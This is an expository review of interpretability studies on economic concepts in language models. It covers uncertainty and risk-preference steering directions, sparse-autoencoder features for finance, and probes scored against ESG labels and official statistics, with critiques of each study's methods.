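Wang and colleagues define economic uncertainty as the spread of possible outcomes, which is separate from how good or bad they are on average. "We expect a 10% drop in sales due to tariffs" is bad news but expresses little uncertainty. "Sales could drop 5%–30% depending on how tariffs develop" expresses a lot. However, the two statements also differ in their average outcome. If every drop between 5% and 30% is equally likely, the average is 17.5%, so the second statement is also worse news. Comparing a definite 10% drop with one equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20% would keep the average the same.

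The experiments used two sets of 200 contrast pairs, with half of each set kept for testing. A program generated the first set by combining 20 topics, such as GDP growth, with nine framings and ten endings. For instance, an uncertain topic "faces a landscape of deep unpredictability", while a certain one "has been hard-coded into the implementation phase". Two of the framings mention a "chaotic interplay" or "moving pieces" regardless of the ending, so these phrases alone don't indicate the label.

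Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the second set in the style of earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. In one pair about computer memory, the uncertain executive has given up predicting which quarter the recovery will come in, and the certain one forecasts 22% growth.

The lexical baseline was a small neural network whose inputs were counts of 40 words associated with risk, such as "unclear" and "unpredictable". It classified 69% of the templated statements and 56% of the earnings-call statements correctly. Four language models scored 98 to 100% accuracy when prompted directly.

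This baseline is too weak to show that the models go beyond wording. Only two of the five uncertain endings contain a word from the list. If all the endings are equally common, a baseline that recognises those two and labels everything else "low" scores 70%, almost exactly the reported score. A baseline that counted every word would probably have scored close to 100%, because the same ten endings appear in the training and test statements. The 56% result is more informative because the earnings-call statements vary much more, but the network's input was still limited to 40 words.

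### Locating and transferring the direction

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct holds this information, copying activations from each uncertain statement into its certain partner. Apart from the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, patching had the largest effect on the full stop at the end of the statement, at layer 12. From about that layer onwards, patching the prompt's last token almost fully restored the answer for the uncertain statement. The information therefore seems to move from the full stop to the last token at around layer 12.

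They computed a mean difference at that full stop for each dataset, using 100 pairs. The cosine between the two directions was 0.50, so the directions overlapped only partly. They then classified test statements in two ways. The first method labelled a statement uncertain if its score along the direction was above zero. The second used the covariance-adjusted Fisher direction, with the threshold halfway between the class averages.

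| Training set | Test set | Threshold at zero | Adjusted direction and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Templates | 100% | 100% |
| Earnings-call style | Earnings-call style | 100% | 100% |
| Earnings-call style | Templates | 100% | 100% |
| Templates | Earnings-call style | 67% | 95.5% |

Separation was perfect only in transfer from the varied statements to the templates, although the paper's abstract describes it as perfect across datasets. In the other direction, the simple classifier got every uncertain statement right but only 34% of the certain ones. Errors on only one side suggest a badly placed threshold. If uncertain statements scored around 5 and certain ones around 1, the ranking would be perfect, yet a threshold of zero would label them all uncertain. The second method changes both the direction and the threshold, so its better result doesn't show which one caused the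 errors. AUROC would have shown this because it measures ranking without depending on a threshold.

The template direction did better at steering. Wang and colleagues added it at the last token while the model classified earnings-call statements. The answers stayed correct at strengths between −2 and 2. Every answer was HIGH at 7 and LOW at −7.

A strength of 7 is a large push, however, because the direction has a length of 1 and the typical activation that Sadeghi and Becker measured at a similar depth in a Llama model of the same size had a length of only about 10. A random push of this size would probably disrupt the model without switching its answers so neatly, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to their direction.

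### Uncertainty or the word HIGH?

Before giving the statement to classify, the prompt defines uncertainty, shows labelled examples and asks for one word, HIGH or LOW. The direction may therefore track the answer the model is about to give instead of uncertainty. Such a direction would classify test statements almost perfectly, because the model's answers are almost perfect. It would transfer between the datasets, because both use the same two answers. Adding it to the model's activations would also switch the answer.

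Putting the statement first or swapping the labels would help rule this out. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse company filings, separates the two stages by position, measuring features for risk concepts both in the paragraph that discloses a risk and at the last token before the model makes its recommendation.

Another problem is that the mean difference, the adjusted classifier and the model's own answer all score about 100% within each dataset, so the results can't show which measures uncertainty best. Both datasets contain only clear cases, whereas an economist needs to rank statements by how uncertain they are. A harder test could use forecasts that sales will fall by 9 to 11%, by 5 to 15% and by 0 to 20%. All three have the same midpoint, so a measure of uncertainty should rise from one to the next. It should not change much if the same ranges describe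 a rise in sales instead.

### From statements to investments

The investment experiment is better evidence against the coming-answer explanation, because the model has to answer with a dollar amount. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a company's recent return, volatility and other financial data, and asked it to split $1,000 between the company's shares and US Treasuries. Some prompts also included one of 40 excerpts from real earnings calls. In one excerpt, Apple said it could not precisely estimate the effect of tariffs.

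Without steering, the share of money in stocks was 14.0 percentage points lower after an uncertain excerpt than after a certain one. It was 5.5 points lower after an uncertain excerpt than with no excerpt, so a certain excerpt raised it by about 8.5 points, more than half of the gap.

The regression controls for the financial data but not for how good the news was. In one excerpt from the certain group, the defence company Northrop Grumman reports strong growth and sales above its forecast. In one from the uncertain group, the chip maker TSMC warns of a possible "big disaster" if it invests carelessly. The pattern has exceptions, such as an excerpt in the certain group in which Starbucks reports a falling profit margin. But unless both groups have the same mix of good and bad news, some of the 14 points could be a reaction to bad news.

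The researchers then held the text fixed and added the uncertainty direction at every token. With both certain and uncertain excerpts, the model generally moved money from shares to Treasuries, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This suggests that the direction carries something closer to uncertainty or pessimism than just the word "HIGH". A direction that only encoded the word might favour a larger investment in shares, or the option the prompt describes as "higher risk".

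The effect did not increase steadily with strength. At a strength of 1, the model bought more stock instead of less, and at strengths above 4 or below -4 it often violated its instructions by allocating more than $1,000. A direction for bad news would probably also reduce investment. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the direction affects economic choices, but does not show that it represents only uncertainty.

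### A single axis for risk

Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem, because a model might avoid a gamble for several reasons. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen looked for a general direction by writing contrasting prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers, then training a sparse linear probe, which gives most of the activation's numbers a weight of zero. The probe's scores reliably ordered several models' choices between lotteries, and shifting the activations slightly along the direction changed those choices as expected.

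Leng and Nguyen also measured patience using discount rates. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $120 in a year has an annual discount rate of 20%, and a more patient person has a lower rate. Steering the models towards risk seeking lowered their implied discount rates, and steering them towards risk aversion raised them. This is the reverse of the relationship in humans, where more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. Creating simulated investors by steering their risk aversion would therefore also shift their patience in the wrong direction.

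In a January 2026 talk, Leng described the axis as a single coordinate for risk that "also governs time preference". A simpler possibility is that the axis means "choose the bigger number". The risky lottery usually has the larger top prize, and the delayed payment is usually larger than the immediate one, so such a direction would make a model look both more risk-seeking and more patient.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, studied patience by training probes to separate short-term from long-term answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then steered the model's choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, a task they had not used to find the direction. Steering moved the point at which the model switched from one payment to the other strongly both ways. Like the risk axis, this direction could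 be confounded with quantity, since the patient choice is also the larger payment. Comparing the two in one model, after removing a direction for large quantities from both, would be a good test of whether risk and patience share a representation.

### Choices and self-descriptions

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested for effects of quantity. They built directions for risk-taking in nine ways and tried each in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two games from psychology. In one, a player turns over cards for points and risks hitting a losing card. In the other, a player earns more money with each pump of a balloon, but any pump may burst the balloon. The models also answered two questionnaires, one about willingness to take risks and one about general personality.

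For each direction, the researchers measured the difference between steering forwards and backwards, then divided it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average. The table gives median effects in these standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on games | Effect on questionnaires |
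|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions built from descriptions of people changed the models' self-reports but had no detectable effect on their play in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions built from the models' choices changed their play but had no detectable effect on their self-reports. A researcher who relies on a steered model's self-reported risk preference could therefore be badly misled about its behaviour.

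The instructions seemed to affect both, but some of them mentioned quantities, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Kocielnik and colleagues computed twelve directions for shortcuts, including large quantities and the wording of the task, and removed them from the steering vectors. The directions from the instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on the games, and most of the loss came from removing quantities. The directions from the models' own choices kept 74%.

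Even these directions were specific to one game. A direction computed from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other, although both involve pursuing a growing reward at a growing risk. If a general appetite for risk determined the choices in both games, much more of the effect should have carried over. This gives good reason to doubt that a single axis covers risk-taking in general. It makes Leng and Nguyen's broader interpretation less likely, but doesn't refute their result for lotteries, which involve a different kind of choice.

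The separation also let the researchers combine directions. They subtracted a direction that increased reported risk-taking from one that increased risk-taking in a game, then steered with the result and with its reverse. In 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, one kind of risk-taking rose while the other fell.

### Generosity and the dictator game

In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Leng and Nguyen found that steering along their risk axis made allocations only slightly more selfish, and that the effect varied between models. They concluded that social preferences are largely separate from risk and time preferences.

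A weak effect is hard to interpret because of how models play this game. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct play 1,000 games with $20 to give away. In the 571 games where it correctly calculated each player's final amount, it gave nothing 35% of the time and half the money 65% of the time, with no amounts in between. If other models' choices cluster in the same way, a small push along a direction that influences those choices could still leave most of them unchanged.

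Ma wanted to control how much a particular variable affected giving. The prompts randomly varied the player's gender and age, whether the player would meet the recipient, and whether the rules allowed taking money as well as giving it. The gender vector $g$ was the mean activation for female players minus the mean for male players, with the parts it shared with the other variables removed. The decision vector $d$ was the mean activation when the model gave $10 minus the mean when it gave nothing. Ma then steered with the projection of $g$ onto $d$:

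$$\frac{g\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d.$$

The projection onto $d$ is always a multiple of $d$. If $d$ is (2, 0), a gender vector of (1, 3) becomes (1, 0), and an age vector of (−3, 1) becomes (−3, 0). The projection discards everything specific to gender or age and leaves only a shift towards or away from giving. The injected vectors for different variables therefore all lie on the same line, although Ma describes them as orthogonal. The method also adds the same vector whether the model's character is male or female, so there is little reason to expect the difference between them to change in a controlled way.

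The results fit this criticism. Ma tried 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers and ran 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations. In 320 combinations, female characters were significantly more or less likely to give than male ones. But 315 of these effects were positive, including many where Ma meant to steer away from "female". The correlation between steering strength and the size of the gender effect was below 0.05.

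Chance alone could produce this pattern. Before steering, being female raised the log-odds of giving by 0.21, but this effect was not significant (standard error about 0.19). If the true effect were 0.21 in every run and steering did nothing, about 20% of the runs would show a significant effect, almost all of them positive. In the experiment, 17% of the runs were significant, and 98% of those were positive. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that steering can adjust the gender effect, although Ma proposes choosing whichever combination gives the desired effect.

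Directions aimed at the decision itself are more promising. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the ten open models they studied favoured splitting money roughly equally. Adding a steering direction reliably made models keep more for themselves. Steering worked less well in a job-search task, where the model repeatedly chose whether to accept an offer or keep looking. Success in steering a single choice may therefore be weak evidence of how a simulated worker or investor will behave over time.

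Rewording the prompt also had large effects. When Cook and colleagues told Mistral Small 3.1 to play the person dividing the money, instead of advising that person, its offers rose by up to 43% of the total. Any steering result obtained with one prompt could therefore look quite different with another.

### Prompts compared with sparse features

Economists usually create simulated investors by describing them in a prompt, for example as "highly risk-averse". Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, argue that such prompts change too many other things at once. They instead steer Google's Gemma 2 9B with features from a sparse autoencoder for that model.

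The autoencoder has 131,072 features, most of them irrelevant to finance. Chen and colleagues chose 46 topics in advance, such as inflation, leverage and risk aversion, rather than labelling every feature. They had a language model write texts about each topic, then assigned features to the topic for which they were most strongly and selectively active. This left 7,278 features. When they steered the model towards a topic and asked for three economic concepts, it produced matching terms, such as "option" and "straddle" for derivatives. This confirms that the features promote the right vocabulary, but they may not accurately measure the topic in a document.

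In the main experiment, the model chose between US Treasuries and a fund tracking the S&P 500. The researchers either told it to be "more risk-averse" by 10%, 20% or a larger percentage, or strengthened one feature, which an outside database labels as avoidance and caution. Both methods raised the probability of choosing Treasuries, but strengthening the feature raised it gradually, while prompting caused sudden jumps. GPT-5.5 showed similar jumps when prompted.

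Chen and colleagues then measured which topics became more or less active when the prompt asked for 100% more risk aversion. Risk aversion rose most, but other topics also changed, by up to about half as much. Feature steering changed the other topics much less.

Part of this advantage comes from the method itself, because adding one feature's direction mainly changes that feature at the layer where it is added, while a prompt affects every layer from the start. A fairer comparison would look at later layers, after the model has processed the change. Some of the side effects are also reasonable. For example, one of the topics that changed was "beta", a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, and a risk-averse investor should care about that.

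The effect on decisions is more persuasive. In one test, the model chose between Project Alpha, with a net present value of $12 million, and Project Beta, with a net present value of $7 million. Both projects carried the same risk, so risk aversion should not affect the choice. With feature steering, the model chose Alpha at every strength tried. When prompts asked for increasing risk aversion, it eventually switched to Beta. Prompts also led it to give the wrong answer when asked whether bond prices rise or fall as interest rates increase.

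The measured topic changes don't establish why the model switched. Features for capital budgeting became less active and features for "Beta" became more active, but the second change may partly reflect that the model was about to choose the project named Beta. The model may also have taken an instruction about risk aversion as a hint that the larger project was the dangerous one. Whatever the cause, prompts are a poor way to isolate risk aversion if they can reverse choices that don't involve risk.

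Feature steering also controlled optimism more finely than prompting did. Chen and colleagues had the model classify about 2.1 million news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price, and it classified 67.6% as good. Weakening a feature for positive sentiment gradually lowered this figure to 58.4%, while prompting the model to be less optimistic lowered it to 0.2% or less. For a strategy of buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news, the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, rose from 4.24 to 4.51 after steering.

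Correcting a forecast is harder to interpret. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model forecast a rise in the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. Strengthening a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates, brought the model's forecasts close to the professionals'. The researchers used the same strength in every month of the sample, which makes the result more convincing than a fix for 2008 alone. But they chose the feature knowing which way the forecast was wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that the model's original forecasts failed to account for the central bank.

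The features were also useful for prediction without steering. A logistic regression on all 7,278 features was 51.45% accurate at predicting whether share prices would rise, compared with 50.90% for a regression on the model's ordinary activations. The portfolio based on the features had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for the one based on the activations. The ordinary activations came from the final layer and the features from an earlier one, so the choice of layer could explain some of the gain.

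These experiments compare sparse features with prompts and with complete activations, but not with a concept direction. A direction computed as the mean difference in activations between risk-averse and risk-seeking texts might also change choices smoothly without affecting the choice between Alpha and Beta. It would be far simpler than an autoencoder with 131,072 features.

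## Scoring probes against expert labels and official statistics

Hazenoot and colleagues compared probe scores with expert labels for sentences from company reports and news, and researchers at the Bank of England compared them with official statistics and company accounts. In both studies, the probes usually matched these sources better than the models' own answers did. Researchers disagree about whether this means that the models' activations contain knowledge missing from their answers.

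### Sentences from company reports

Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance. For each topic, 500 of the sentences came from a keyword search. A keyword did not guarantee a positive label, since "green" might describe a traffic light.

Hazenoot and colleagues stacked ridge probes from almost every layer of four frozen models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the sentences into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The table compares the accuracy of the best probe for each topic with several alternatives. The models' own answers were scored on a test set of 500 sentences, and the other methods on all 2,000.

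| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.731 |
| List of 16 concept words | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.741 |
| Best own answer | 0.930 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| Word counts | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.856 |
| Embedding model | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.836 |
| Best linear probe | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.897 |

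The fine-tuned classifiers are small language models whose weights another team had trained for this task. The best probes came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points of them, which is impressive for general-purpose models not adapted to the subject. However, the best-probe row slightly overstates how well probes perform, because it reports the best result across four models and three pooling methods.

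The result looks less impressive when compared with the simpler baselines. On governance, word counts scored only 0.8 points below the best probe, and always answering "no" would be right 73% of the time. On social sentences, the embedding model scored 0.3 points above the best probe, but its accuracy varied by much more than that across the five parts, so the two are effectively tied.

The embedding model's poor accuracy on governance is also misleading, because it ranked the sentences at least as well as the best probe (AUROC 0.918 against 0.913). Its classifier gave both classes equal weight in training, although only 27% of the sentences were about governance, and it labelled too many sentences positive. A different threshold would probably have removed most of the probe's lead in accuracy.

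Small differences in accuracy mean little when the labels are uncertain. All three experts agreed on 92% of the social sentences, 90% of the environmental ones and 87% of the governance ones. In one disputed case, a company describes its business as "economically, socially and environmentally conscious", but the dataset labels the sentence not environmental.

To compare the probes directly with the models' own answers, Hazenoot and colleagues retrained the probes on 1,000 sentences and tested both on the same 500. The probes scored higher in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUROC. Nine of the twelve differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

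The probes also beat the first direction from the Recursive Feature Machine in all twelve combinations, by 4.3 points on average, though only five of these differences were significant. Part of this lead may come from the probe learning how much weight to give each layer, while the Recursive Feature Machine score was a plain average over all layers. Beaglehole and colleagues often used stacking, which also learns these weights, so the comparison doesn't test their method at its strongest.

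### Sensitivity to the prompt and the number of labels

Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven framing prompts for governance on three of the models. One was the bare sentence, one asked a short question, and five defined governance by listing examples such as board structures and ethics codes. They retrained and retested each method with every prompt.

| Method | Gap in accuracy between best and worst prompt |
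|---|---|
| First direction from the Recursive Feature Machine | 7.6 to 9.0 points |
| Probe on the last token | 3.2 to 4.8 points |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.6 to 2.4 points |

Including a definition in the prompt made the biggest difference. The probe's accuracy on the last token of the bare sentence was 0.834 for Llama and 0.826 for the smaller Qwen model. The best prompt with a definition raised accuracy to 0.874 and 0.858. Small changes in wording, such as "address" instead of "discuss", usually had no significant effect.

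The definition probably helps bring the relevant information to the last token. Averaging relies less on the last token because it also includes the tokens of the sentence, which came before the question in most of these prompts. Averaging is probably the better choice for someone who can't test many prompts, even if another pooling method might do slightly better with the ideal prompt.

A few hundred labels were enough for a useful probe. The averages below cover all twelve combinations of model and topic.

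| Training labels | Average accuracy of the probes | Lead over the own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.863 | 1.9 points |
| 250 | 0.884 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.904 | 6.1 points |

With 100 labels, the probe matched or beat the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations, and with 250 labels it did so in eleven. Governance needed the most labels. On Llama, the governance probe scored 0.795 with 100 labels, below the 0.820 of the model's own answer, but reached 0.876 with 1,000 labels.

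### Does a higher score mean more of the concept?

An index of environmental disclosure, for example, should measure how much a report discusses the environment, but the expert labels only mark whether each sentence is about it. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore built artificial paragraphs of ten sentences, with zero to ten of them about the topic. They made 30 paragraphs for each number of on-topic sentences, or 330 per topic, and scored each paragraph as a whole.

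The rank correlation between a paragraph's score and its number of sentences about the topic was 0.82 to 0.93 for probes on the average of all tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the paragraphs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For probes with whichever pooling method had worked best on single sentences, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.89, so the best method for classifying sentences was often not the best for measuring how much a paragraph discussed the topic. For the Recursive Feature Machine's average over five directions, it was 0.41 to 0.83.

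The averaged probes had an advantage that follows from the arithmetic. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and the paragraph has $T$ tokens, then

$$d\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\Big)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}d\cdot h_t.$$

A linear probe's score for the average activation is the average of its scores for the tokens. Suppose governance sentences score 2, other sentences score 0, and all have the same length. A ten-sentence paragraph then scores 0.6 with three governance sentences and 0.8 with four. Any averaged linear score that separates the two kinds of sentence will rise as governance sentences are added, unless the surrounding text changes the activations a lot. A count of governance words would rise too. The high correlations mostly confirm that the surrounding text doesn't change the activations much.

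The test also measures how much of a text expresses a concept, not how strongly. "Rates may need to rise" and "Rates must rise sharply" each count as one hawkish sentence, but an economist would want the second to score higher. Hazenoot and colleagues note that testing for strength would require labels from people who grade how strongly a text expresses the concept, and they know of no ESG dataset that has them.

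### County and company statistics

In *Revealing economic facts*, Bank of England researchers Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) probed language models for facts about places and companies rather than properties of a text. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and fitted a ridge regression to predict the official figure from the activation at the last token. They then compared the regression's predictions with the number the model wrote next. All the official figures were public before the models finished training, so the comparison tests what the models had absorbed, not whether they could predict the future.

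Their two largest datasets covered 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed US companies. For the counties, they held out whole states, so a probe could not do well just by learning what was typical of a state from its other counties. For Llama 3 8B, the table shows rank correlations with the true figures.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
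| County income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| County mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Company total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Company return on assets | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Company price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Company cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |

The probe had little or no advantage over the model's written answers on common statistics such as population, which the model often gave exactly for large counties, but it did much better on rarer ones. Across the county and company statistics, its average advantage was 0.16 in rank correlation for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The comparison for the larger model may have favoured the written answers, because they came from the full model while the probe used a heavily compressed copy.

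A few statistics account for much of the probe's average lead over the written answers. Over the nine company statistics, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe led by an average of 17 points. The lead falls to 11 without the cost-to-revenue ratio, for which the written answer was a very weak baseline, with a correlation of about zero.

Buckmann and colleagues also found that a few dozen labelled examples were often enough for the probe to beat the written answers. With 50, it did so on nearly all the statistics. The probe beat both a model trained to reason at length before answering and the ordinary model it was based on for most statistics. The reasoning model used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model, and improved substantially on three county statistics. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap may differ in current ones.

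### What the county probes learned

A probe can predict a county's figure for overdue mortgages even if the model doesn't contain that figure. The model may instead represent that the county is poor, rural or in the South. The regression can then learn from the labels how these features relate to overdue mortgages, much as an economist might estimate missing data from income and location.

Buckmann and colleagues tested how much the probes depend on the statistic in the prompt by giving the model only a name and year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". For companies, this shorter prompt worked as well as the full sentence for most statistics, so those probes seem to rely on general knowledge about the company. The full sentence worked better for regions, so naming the statistic brings out some information specific to it, or at least makes the relevant features easier to read.

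Probes did not transfer reliably between statistics. A small neural network trained on all the other statistics in a dataset usually predicted the remaining one less well than the language model's written answer did. Training on unemployment in Britain and Europe to predict unemployment in the US also did worse on average. One would expect better transfer if the activations held each number in a common format, ready to be written down.

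Moving probes between levels of geography was more successful. Probes trained on figures for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. predicted most county statistics better than the models' written answers did, which could be useful where a government publishes only state figures. But the Llama models' predictions for county population were worse than random, and a researcher would need some county figures to detect such a failure.

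Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether the activations add anything to ordinary economic data. They hid some of the known statistics and filled them in with standard methods, with and without 25 summary numbers from the activations. Including those numbers reduced the average error by 14% for US counties. This is good evidence that the activations contain useful information about places, whatever form it takes.

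### Do activations contain more than the model's answers?

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say", and Hazenoot and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their company sentences. A talk about the 2023 paper *Cognitive Dissonance* describes the typical evidence, in which a model answers about 70% of questions correctly and a probe on its activations reaches about 75%. This gap does not by itself show that the model knows the truth in the other 5% of cases but says something false.

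A probe whose accuracy is five percentage points higher than the model's could correct 5% of the model's answers and spoil none, or correct 20% and spoil 15%. The accuracy totals are the same either way. In the second case, the probe and the model make quite different mistakes, and the probe isn't simply revealing information already encoded in the model.

Activations could plausibly contain more information than the model's answer does. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model predicts its answer to a multiple-choice question only from the final layer's activation at the last token. A separate predictor can also read the earlier layers, and may find information there that the final layer has lost.

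But the probe usually has other advantages. It is trained on labelled examples, which also calibrate its scores, and the researcher may have compared it with a poor prompt. These advantages probably explain much of the gap, though not all of it.

### The advantage of labelled examples

The ESG results suggest that a probe's performance depends heavily on its training labels. The probes' average lead over the models' own answers tripled when the number of labels rose from 100 to 1,000, although the activations stayed the same. Word-count classifiers trained on the labels also beat all four models' own answers on social and governance sentences, in both accuracy and AUROC. These classifiers have no access to a model's internals, so beating a model's own answers is not in itself evidence of hidden knowledge.

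Labels can teach a classifier which sentences the experts counted as on topic. For example, the experts did not count a sentence about bodies that promote "a disciplined risk culture" as governance, but a model given only a short definition might reasonably label it as governance. The environmental topic seems to have a clearer boundary. On that topic, the best of the models' own answers beat word counts by 4.7 points, and the probes' lead over the models' own answers was smallest.

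In the Bank of England study, the probe was trained on labels for the same statistic, while the model usually wrote its answer without seeing any examples. Putting five examples in the prompt did not improve the written answers on average, but the main probes had thousands available.

For burglary rates in 244 European regions, the written answers had a rank correlation of −0.43 with the true rates, compared with 0.62 for the probe. Anyone with the true rates for a few dozen regions could notice that the ranking was backwards and reverse it. This would raise the correlation of the written answers to 0.43 and remove most of the gap, using labels but no activations.

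Buckmann and colleagues also tried to predict a statistic without its true labels. They trained a neural network on the model's own written answers for that statistic and the true figures for the other statistics. Its predictions beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 points, probably because errors in individual answers partly cancel out when the network fits a pattern across many places or companies. This is the study's best evidence that activations contain more information than a single written answer. The gain is less than half of the probe's 16-point lead, although the two averages cover different sets of statistics.

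### Calibration

A score is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 70% of them. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.4 and is right on 40%. The error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. A researcher could reduce it to zero by replacing every 0.9 with 0.7, without changing the ranking of the answers or looking at any activations.

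In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They fitted probes to predict whether each forecast would turn out to be right. Their main probe uses products of activations, so it isn't strictly linear. It distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. But it was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time.

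The probe therefore gave more useful probabilities than the stated confidence, but it was no better at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones. The probe was trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, so a fairer comparison would have used those outcomes to adjust the stated confidence too.

Sarfati and colleagues did make this adjustment in a test on competition mathematics. For a model trained to state its confidence accurately, the adjusted confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities of the words in the response. Before this training, the difference was larger, at 0.894 to 0.752. Adjusting the confidence scale cannot remove differences in ranking, so these results support the claim that the activations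 contain extra information.

In forecasting tests on two general-purpose GLM models, probes also ranked forecasts better than the models' stated confidence did, by about 0.1 AUROC. After excluding cases where the reasoning read by the probe already contained the model's answer or probability, the lead was 0.110 for the larger model and 0.055 for the smaller one. Only the larger model's lead was statistically significant. One explanation for the different results is that training a model on forecasts helps it express more of what its activations contain.

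Calibration matters less in the Bank of England study, because rank correlation doesn't change when every answer is rescaled in the same way. In the ESG study, calibration explains some of the gap in accuracy but not the gap in AUROC. On environmental sentences, the probe on Llama beat Llama's own answers by 7.4 points in accuracy but only 0.014 in AUROC, so most of the accuracy lead came from the threshold. On governance sentences, the probe on Gemma beat Gemma's own answers by 10.4 points and 0.080, and a better threshold would have removed only part of the difference.

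### Asking the question differently

The size of a gap also depends on how the researcher obtains the model's answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a mean difference between correct and incorrect answers from only 50 questions and used it to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests. On a set of school science questions, this method was 80% accurate with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 48% for the model's own answers.

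The model's own answers came from cloze scoring, in which the researcher puts each option after the question separately and picks the one whose words the model assigns the highest probability. A common phrase can therefore score higher than the correct answer. Another common method is to list the options together with letters and ask the model for a letter.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output reflects. But they measured the models' own answers only with cloze scoring. Lettered options let a model compare the choices before answering, which might have narrowed the gap between the probes and the models' answers. A claim about what a model can say should compare the probe with the best available way of asking the model.

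The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A direction computed from other TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy by 38 to 52 points over cloze scoring. The direction from science questions raised it by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models. The TruthfulQA direction may partly reflect how the dataset's correct answers are written, for instance that they are more cautious, so some of the gain may not come from hidden knowledge about each question.

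In a more practical test, Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five answers that a model wrote to each trivia question. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answers, although perfect choices would have given 46.7%. The apparent extra knowledge therefore did not help the model answer questions in this setting. The researchers attribute this to differences between free-form answers and the short ones used to compute the direction.

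Buckmann and colleagues chose their prompt more carefully. They tried four kinds and used the one that worked best on average, which produced a number for every statistic. Some of the others did much worse. With five examples in the prompt, the model gave a usable answer for overdue mortgages only 20% of the time. They also checked by hand their rules for extracting numbers, removed impossible values, and compared both methods on the same counties and companies. Missing answers therefore can't explain the gap, though misread units might still affect a few statistics.

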